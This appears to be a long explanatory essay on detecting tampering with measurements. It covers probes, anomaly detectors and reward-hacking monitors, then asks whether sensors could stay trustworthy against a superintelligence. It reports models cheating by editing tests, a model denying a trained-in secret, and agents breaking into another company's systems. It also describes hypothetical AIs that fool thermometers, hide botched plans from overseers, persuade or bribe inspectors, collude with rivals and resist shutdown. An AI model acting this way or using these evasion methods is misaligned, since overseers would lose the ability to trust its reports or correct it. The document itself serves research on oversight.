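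One simple baseline trains the model on the trusted set, on the assumption that it will also recognize real success elsewhere. The method that did best on most datasets instead uses examples in which the measurements disagree. In the diamond dataset, disagreement means that something has interfered with at least one measurement. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to distinguish these examples from trusted ones. They then applied it to programs that had passed all three checks. With three thermometers, the probe would learn from attacks on one or two of them to recognize an attack on all three.

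A second probe learned to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look stranger than genuine successes. A third method first removed information about the measurements from the internal state, so that a probe could not simply repeat them. A fourth method left some untrusted examples out of part of the training, and it helped only on the diamond dataset.

Roger and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how close the best methods came to a probe trained on the true answers in the diamond dataset. In the stories, that probe was almost perfect and none of the methods came near it. Some simple methods scored below 0.5 there, so they tended to rank fakes above genuine successes. The methods may have failed on functions because a wrong function often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, which makes disagreement between tests weak evidence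 of tampering.

Even an imperfect detector could be useful in training. One in five diamond programs that pass all three checks is fake. If a detector discarded 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine successes, only one in 37 of the remaining programs would be fake. But an AI system that learned from those programs might learn whichever tricks the detector missed. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers wrote the examples in advance and no model was trying to get past the detector.

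In *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, the researchers expect the probe for tampering to be useful in practice but call it "not a robust technique". A reader who reviewed the post noted that the paper had only two citations at the time. The approach requires reliable, redundant measurements, which the reviewer doubted people could build for most important tasks.

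### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in a question and to make a systematic error when the name Bob appears. For example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's questions only if its first digit was one too high.

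The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe could have learned to predict whatever the model was about to answer, which would have been correct for Alice and wrong for Bob. Most probes followed the truth instead. On average, a probe that learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on the hard questions, and one that learned the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, which corresponds to a score of

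0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.79.

When the test questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89% of the gap. These results are encouraging because training could have produced something like a human simulator and usually didn't. But Bob's errors follow simple rules, and the models had already learned the correct answers for Alice. Methods that used no labelled answers did much worse when the researchers trained them on all the questions, recovering at most 36%.

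### Success for an unusual reason

Overseers may not need to know the right answer if they can tell that something unusual produced the result. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking inside the model for such cases. Researchers would collect many examples in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and find the mechanism that normally leads the model to predict that image. They would then check whether the same mechanism accounts for the prediction in each new case. If the model predicts a diamond on camera because a thief will leave a replica, the usual mechanism does not account for the prediction.

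Nobody had a precise definition of "explanation" to put into a program, so experiments have used statistical substitutes. Mallen and colleagues turned each question into a list of numbers x, one from a probe at each layer of the model. They calculated the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question lay from them:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

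With only one probe, D would be the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. The detector was trained without any examples of Bob's errors, but it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

That score was probably too high. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that every normal question contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. They replaced the two names with two groups of 16 names and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, in all but one task.

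The results depended heavily on the task and the model. These are average scores across the detectors for four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The population task is hard to interpret because its easy and hard questions accidentally had very different proportions of true answers. The sentiment task had no such imbalance, and the average detector still performed close to chance. The best detector for that task scored 0.76, but overseers who don't know the truth would have trouble choosing it in advance.

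Running several detectors would not help much either. Two detectors measured how unusual an internal state is, and their scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. They therefore tended to fail in the same places, which is another common-cause failure. Detectors that measured how parts of the model affected its answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but a simple combination of the two kinds did not improve the results.

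There may also be a theoretical limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates it with Fermat's test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then for every whole number a,

aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n.

Most numbers that are not prime fail this test for some a, but a few pass it for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because subtracting 1 from its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who knew only Fermat's test could not tell whether a number had passed because it was prime or because of this coincidence.

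Better tests can distinguish the two, but mathematicians needed centuries to find them. A model might likewise predict a diamond on camera for two different reasons that no efficient test can separate. If so, understanding the model's internal state would not help, however well people did it. The opposite claim is that different mechanisms can always be told apart. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. He also knew of no clear counterexample to it.

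### Models that cheat on programming tests

Developers now have real examples of models that satisfy a measurement without doing the task, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, list reports from several laboratories. OpenAI found that a model flattered its users, and Anthropic found models using test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks. In a more serious incident, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into another company's systems to get the answers to a security benchmark. Wong and colleagues mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation for the break-in.

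Outside researchers have seen similar behaviour. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave programming tasks to commercial coding agents in a setting that made cheating easy. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly on some tasks. A language model that reviewed their work was very good at catching unambiguous cases without access to the agents' internal states.

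A detector that reads a model's internal states can give an earlier warning, while the model is still writing. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to cheat. They compared their detector's results with GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cheating that the detector catches and has a maximum of 1. For models trained only on cheating examples, the detector scored between 0.78 and 0.96. But the researchers had trained it to tell a cheating model from an ordinary one, so it may have partly learned to recognize the model rather than the cheating.

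In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual attempts instead. Their dataset contains 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, in some of which it could edit the tests. The labels include unsuccessful attempts to cheat, such as deleting one failing test when another still fails. The detector combined the model's internal state with features of the finished files. It scored 0.997, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as the earlier benchmarks, and took only 8 milliseconds.

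The researchers also used versions of the detector that read only the internal state to penalize cheating during further training. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detectors remained accurate as the model changed. This is stronger evidence than a test on fixed examples, but Wong and colleagues found that some detectors can lose accuracy when developers train a model against them.

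Jiang and colleagues' cheating rates don't measure how often models cheat in normal use, because the prompts explicitly permitted cheating. The model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when it was given a neutral prompt and could not change the tests. The cheating also left visible evidence. When the model could edit the tests, 98% of the attempts labelled as cheating had changed them, and another AI model could label attempts by reading the files. The overseers in the vault have no such record to check.

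### Secrets that developers put there

Other experiments come closer to testing concealment. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. For example, one model wrote replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Several techniques helped an AI auditor guess the secret, including some that did not need access to the model's internal state.

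The problem is harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. Anthropic's *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit it. AI agents that investigated these models sometimes found relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

In both projects, developers chose the secret and trained the model to deny it, so neither tested a model that had worked out for itself how to avoid a particular detector. Researchers can score a detector only if they know the secret or the true state of the vault. Mallen and colleagues therefore used questions that people could answer and treated the harder ones as a stand-in for questions that nobody can answer. A high score in such an experiment is some evidence that the method would also detect tampering that people can't recognize, but it can't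 confirm this.

### From test files to thermometers

None of these experiments used a physical sensor. Suppose an AI system runs the farmer's equipment and is rewarded for higher income. It might find that running a heater near the weather station on mild afternoons triggers the insurance payment. A probe could perhaps detect this in the system's internal state before the system switched on the heater.

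To train the probe, however, the insurer would need examples in which it was certain that nobody had tampered with the thermometer. It would have to get them from a guarded station or an inspector, just as arms inspectors need a reference warhead they already trust. If those examples included a few afternoons when someone had heated the thermometer, the probe would learn to treat heating as normal.

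The insurer would also need the system's real internal state. If the system runs on the farmer's own server, the farmer could send numbers recorded on a day when the heater was off. Remote attestation might prevent this, provided the farmer can't extract the server's keys. And if the farmer heats the thermometer with a hair dryer and the AI system doesn't detect it, the system's internal state will contain no trace of the tampering.

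## Whether humans could keep trustworthy sensors against a superintelligence

So far, sensors have had to withstand attackers with roughly human abilities. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including the design of chips and measuring instruments. No experiment can yet show whether sensors would withstand one, so any answer has to rely on argument.

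Suppose a superintelligence runs the farm and wants the insurance payment. It might also design the insurer's next thermometers, run the factory that makes them, or talk to the people who inspect them. The insurer would still rely on the same assumptions as before: that the key is secret, the factory is honest, separate instruments fail independently, nobody can predict an inspection, and no signal travels faster than light.

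### Limits that hold for any attacker

The last assumption is the safest. A timely reply still proves that something able to answer the challenge is nearby, whoever built it. The insurer should not subtract any processing time, because a superintelligence might build a chip that answers faster than expected. The insurer also needs a clock that the prover can't alter.

A prover that has copied the key could still fake its position with the attack that Chandran and colleagues described. Quantum position checks would make this harder, but part of their security depends on the fact that no one today can distribute many entangled photons. A superintelligence might well distribute far more, though it still couldn't copy a photon in an unknown state.

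Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that even the most powerful AI cannot prove a false theorem. People could let it search for proofs and check the results with a simple program that it did not write. One existing checker has only 300 lines of code. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, similarly argue that formally secure software is equally secure against attackers of any intelligence, provided the assumptions behind the proof are true, including the assumption that the hardware works as its designers intended.

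### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

A signature protects a reading only if nobody can compute the secret key from the public one. No one has proved that this is impossible for the signatures in everyday use. Cryptographers believe the underlying mathematical problems are hard because experts have tried for decades to solve them and failed, but AI systems have now begun to succeed at some of this work.

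In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always been in the mathematics, so more careful programming would not have prevented them.

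The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Neither the companies nor the NCSC named the affected algorithms, so a weather service can't tell whether its thermometers' signatures use one of them.

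The replacements may have weaknesses too. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, discusses a separate quantum attack on the kind of problem behind several post-quantum standards. The attack is useless in practice, because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break the smallest version in use. But the group thinks improvements are likely. It recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that let people replace a scheme quickly.

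Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on the worst case, in which AI systems undermine "all of our hard problems". Even then, the insurer could authenticate readings without relying on any hard problem. The insurer loads the thermometer with a long list of random numbers and keeps a copy. For each dated reading, written as a number m, the thermometer takes the next two numbers on the list, a and b, and sends the tag

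t = am + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. A forger who sees m and t learns nothing about a, because every possible a fits with some b. To attach a valid tag to a different reading m′, the forger has to guess the remainder of a(m′ − m), and all p possible values are equally likely. If p is 2⁶¹ − 1, the forgery succeeds about once in two billion billion attempts, however much computing power the forger has.

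One reading a minute for 20 years would use up about 170 megabytes of random numbers, which would fit on a cheap memory card. Unlike with a public signature, only someone who holds the list can check the tag, and anyone who holds the list can also forge readings. The prover therefore could not forge readings through mathematical ability alone and would have to get the numbers from the thermometer or the insurer's office.

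### Hardware that erases its keys

Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect such secrets with "provably compliant hardware", devices that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. A device could carry sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. If a sensor detected tampering, the device would warn others on its network and erase its keys. Johnston and colleagues' prototype seal worked on this principle, but Tegmark and Omohundro hope to prove that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

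Erasure suits this purpose because no amount of intelligence can recover a random key once every copy is gone. But the device must first detect the intrusion, and the sensors it uses for that are also trusted inputs. A superintelligence could look for a way to read the key without triggering any of them. Human attackers have already extracted secrets from the faint light that a running chip emits.

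More sensitive tripwires cause more false alarms. If storms and bumps make 1% of thermometers erase their keys each year, a network of 10,000 loses 100 a year even without an attack. The prover could cause more losses by shaking the cases, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could use self-destruction to disable devices.

The insurer can deal with this by refusing to pay when the thermometer stops reporting, so that the farm's AI gains nothing by breaking it. But if the sensors monitor the AI itself, it may gain just by stopping their reports. People could have the AI's power switch off automatically whenever the sensors stop reporting, but after a few shutdowns caused by thunderstorms, they would be tempted to override the rule.

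### What a proof about hardware leaves out

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is safe enough. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be derived from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

This works for a computer program with finitely many states and exact rules. For a physical device, the axioms describe the world and may be wrong. A proof covers every world that fits the axioms. If the axioms leave out the light that a chip emits, our world does not fit them, and an attack may succeed despite the proof. The lack of a proof is also less alarming than has been suggested, because the violation might occur only in a world that fits the axioms but differs from ours.

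Tegmark and Omohundro call for engineers to bound the error in their physical models. That error adds to the proof's chance of failure, just as the chance of a false log added to the soundness error in the farmer's case. The bound has to hold for every attack the prover might try. If engineers test 1,000 attacks and all of them fail, that is little evidence about an attack that a superintelligence has chosen because the model describes it badly.

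In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. It holds at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, some ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond. Another commenter objected that engineers base their models on measurements rather than on this theory, and add safety margins for what they can't calculate. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen ice could not predict how water freezes under pressure.

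Both points are reasonable, and a superintelligence might narrow the gap between them by doing derivations that people cannot. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 forecast that AI would do much of the work of finding proofs has also held up well. People would still have to check what each theorem states. Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that even computer-checked proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, which often takes human experts to judge. For example, a theorem about "every attack" does not cover attacks with a hair dryer if its definition of an attack omits them.

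Better physics can't show that the thermometer in the field matches the one in the proof. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* treats this as a basic obstacle. Inspectors would have to take the machine apart to compare every wire and transistor with the design, and that much access would create its own security risks. Dickson expects that proofs about physical machines will need to be accompanied by intensive, continuous inspection.

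Dickson uses Mars missions to show how much a proof can leave out. Engineers used formal methods to check that the Perseverance lander's onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds favors putting the effort into working out directly what could go wrong.

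Peterson and colleagues suggest a way to check a chip from an untrusted factory. Engineers would use a chip whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture and give the processor a different random layout on each copy, so the factory couldn't know where the important parts would end up. The authors argue that a change that corrupted most layouts would be large enough to see under an electron microscope.

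This removes the easiest kind of hardware Trojan, but some circuits that load the layout stay in the same place on every copy, so a factory could attack those. The microscope must also be trusted, and the prover may have designed its image software. Even Peterson and colleagues think the method would be too slow to be widely adopted. It would make processors at least ten times slower, and security measures that reduce performance by more than 3% rarely become widespread.

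### Old instruments and simple ones

A prover can't have planted anything in an instrument that people built before the prover existed. Kütt and Glaser used this argument for their 1970s processor. But the argument doesn't rule out accidental flaws, such as the mathematical weaknesses found in 2026, which an attacker could have exploited even though nobody planted them.

The cryptography built into old sensors can also become outdated. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is changing faster than usual and that organisations must keep pace. A thermometer that accepts new software can switch to a better signature scheme, but the prover may find a way to send it software too. One that accepts no updates is safe from this but keeps its old scheme.

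Old instruments also wear out. Suppose a weather service has 10,000 trusted sensors, and 5% of those still working fail each year. After t years, the number left is

10,000 × 0.95ᵗ,

or about 3,600 after 20 years and 770 after 50. If the service replaces every sensor that fails, new ones outnumber the originals after 14 years. A prover that controls the new sensors can then set the median of all the readings, even though almost half the network is still honest. It could get there sooner by damaging the old ones. If 20% failed each year, only about 115 would remain after 20 years.

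The service could keep most of its sensors in a guarded store, where they might last longer. But it would eventually need a factory it could trust, and its machines would wear out too.

Keeping simple instruments trustworthy is manageable. A glassblower can make a mercury thermometer without any chips and mark its scale at 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in boiling water, under standard air pressure. A second glassblower can check the work. Modern chips are much harder to replace because the factories that make them rely on many other chips.

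Whether simple instruments are enough therefore depends on what people have to measure. A mercury thermometer would be enough for the farmer's policy, and a basic electricity meter could show how much power a data centre draws. Peterson and colleagues think that monitoring for biological weapons or advanced nanotechnology would require checks at the molecular level. Making instruments for that would require advanced equipment, which the prover might have designed.

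### Making tampering harder than complying

A sensor doesn't have to be impossible to fool. It may be enough that fooling it costs the prover more than doing what people asked. Suppose a company pays an AI system to keep a cold store below 5°C, which takes $200 of electricity a day. If there is only one thermometer, putting a bag of ice next to it is much cheaper. With n thermometers spread among the crates, the AI does better by cooling the store if

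K + ns > C,

where K is the cost of finding a way to fool the thermometers, s is the additional cost of fooling each one, and C is the cost of cooling. If ice costs $15 per thermometer per day and K is close to zero, 14 thermometers are enough.

However, if all the thermometers run the same software, a single flaw may let the AI falsify them all. Then s is almost zero, and adding more thermometers has almost no effect. A superintelligence might also find flaws much more easily than the company expects, which lowers K. Hardening therefore works best when each fake takes separate physical work. The farm's AI could also heat the air itself, but warming a valley 10 km long and 10 km wide by 2°C, up to a height of 100 metres, would take almost 7 gigawatt-hours of heat, or the full output of a large power station for about seven hours. The readings would then be true, though the insurer might still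 object that the AI had caused the warming.

Increasing the resources needed to fool the sensors is also a poor deterrent when complying would defeat the prover's purpose. An AI that wants to keep running may be willing to use whatever resources tampering requires to avoid shutting down.

### Hidden sensors and experiments that mislead

People could try to hide some sensors from the prover, or run new experiments when they suspect a fake. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines how these strategies could fail in the vault that Christiano and colleagues imagined. It claims that the failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are.

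Suppose people install a second camera, keep its images from the AI and use them to judge whether the diamond is still there. The AI might spot the camera or infer its position from people's past behaviour. A reporter that imitates human judgement could then predict what the camera would show and give the answer people would reach after seeing its images. If it is unsure whether the camera exists, it can still answer as though people had seen the images.

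Overseers who control all of the AI's data can train the system first, install the camera afterwards and never train the system on the camera's images. The system's plans are then unlikely to account for that camera. This is a sensible precaution for a system that knows only what people show it, but it protects much less against one that can send a robot to look around the vault.

Experiments can also fail because a test meant to expose a fake could itself tamper with an honest vault and produce convincing evidence of fraud. This could happen if people asked a second AI to design the test, for instance by guiding them through building an X-ray machine. If an AI can produce such evidence in any vault, a positive result doesn't show whether the vault was honest before the test.

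One possible remedy is to trust only short tests, on the theory that exposing a real fraud should take fewer steps than faking evidence of one. The Center shows why this may not work. Suppose faking evidence of fraud in an honest vault takes 200 steps, and exposing a real fraud takes one step for every ten the tampering took beyond the first hundred. Exposing the fraud then takes ten steps if the tampering took 200, but 300 steps if it took 3,100. Because 300 is more than the 200 steps needed to fake evidence against an untouched vault, the heavily falsified vault looks more honest than the untouched one.

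Overseers might also watch for plans that resemble obvious tampering, because a slightly botched fake should be easy to see. The AI could guard against this by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless the hash of its next 50,000 actions matches a stored value. Any change to the plan would then shut the AI down, so overseers would find no botched versions.

In the Center's most extreme case, no test works. The AI has secretly built an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the vault with copies. If somebody breaks an egg to test it, the machines imitate the cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. This is a counterexample to the claim that some experiment always reveals the truth. But the AI would first need astonishing manufacturing abilities and free access to the vault. Overseers who could stop it from building the first machines would not have to tell the copies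 from the real objects.

### Inspectors and rival AIs

Random inspections protect best against tampering that takes longer to undo than the inspector takes to arrive. Rolling dice to decide where to inspect makes the choice hard to predict, but the prover may still see the inspector coming. If the farm's AI can switch off a heater in one second, a minute's warning is enough to hide the tampering. But if an altered chip takes a day to replace, an inspector who arrives within an hour of the dice roll could find it.

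The AI could also try to win over the inspector. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to influence people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, which makes small groups with great power attractive targets. Sending several inspectors helps little if the same argument or threat works on all of them. Peterson and colleagues doubt that people are gullible enough for an isolated superintelligence to talk its handlers into releasing it, but say they cannot rule it out.

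Peterson and colleagues also propose relying on other AI systems. Many superintelligences, none of them dominant, would work for different people and check one another as the branches of a government do. Physical monitoring would likewise depend on "a mutually-watching system of watchers", which several countries would switch on at the same time.

Rival AIs are most useful when people can easily check what they find. As Green explains, anyone can confirm the attack on a weaker version of HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. People don't have to trust the AI that found the attack. Similarly, if a rival told the insurer that a certain sound makes the thermometer read two degrees high, the insurer could play that sound near a thermometer and check the reading.

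The insurer learns much less when a rival reports no flaw. The rival may have missed the flaw, kept the discovery for its own use, or agreed with the prover to stay silent. Paying for proven flaws would help, unless the prover offered more for silence. Two AIs that both want less supervision might collude without being paid. Several rivals may also miss the same flaws, as the models in Kota's experiment tended to make the same mistakes.

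### People's own senses

People can also go to the station and look. The prover didn't design their eyes and can't reprogram them. A visitor can see a heater beside the thermometer, or notice frost on the grass while the thermometer reads 22°C. If each inspector saw five stations a day, 250 days a year, only eight would be needed to visit all 10,000 stations once a year.

But an annual visit leaves the station unobserved on most days, and unaided senses are not very precise. Few people could reliably tell 22.3°C from 20.3°C by feel, and nobody can see radio waves or what a chip is computing. People need instruments for those things, and their senses help mainly by letting them read simple instruments directly, such as a mercury thermometer.

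Most people would also have to learn the result from someone else. If the inspector reports by phone or video, the prover could imitate the inspector. Meeting in person avoids this but limits how far and how fast reliable news can spread. A prover that could control what people perceive, for example through drugs or implants, would leave them with no independent evidence.

### How much the prover already controls

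Much of the disagreement is about the prover's position when the checking begins. The hopeful arguments are strongest for a superintelligence confined to a data centre that people built, before it has designed any of the sensors. It may find accidental flaws in the sensors or try to persuade its overseers, but it can't have altered old thermometers or stolen a list of random numbers that was always kept away from networks. Its rivals, if it has any, would still have their own laboratories and factories.

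The same arguments weaken as the AI takes over physical work. Once it designs most new chips, people can no longer assume that chips are made honestly, and two sensors of different brands may share a hidden flaw. If it also runs transport and communications, it can follow inspectors and change their reports. Large numbers of tiny machines become a realistic concern only if the AI can make them unnoticed. By then, the speed-of-light limit and the one-time tags would still hold, but people might have no trustworthy clock or thermometer to use them with.

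Good sensors in known places also help little if the AI builds somewhere else. A commenter on Dickson's post suggested that an AI could build factories underground or off the planet, and Omohundro called the problem of hidden AI "potentially huge". Omohundro hopes that widespread sensor networks could find such sites, and that proofs could assure everyone that the sensors transmit nothing unless they detect a specified danger. Those networks would have to be in place before the AI could influence who built them.

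People would also have to know how much the AI controlled, which they would judge partly from factory records, satellite pictures and inspection reports. If the AI can already falsify those, it can control most factories while appearing to control none. People therefore need to set aside trusted instruments, and learn to make more of them, while they can still check those records in ways that don't depend on the AI.
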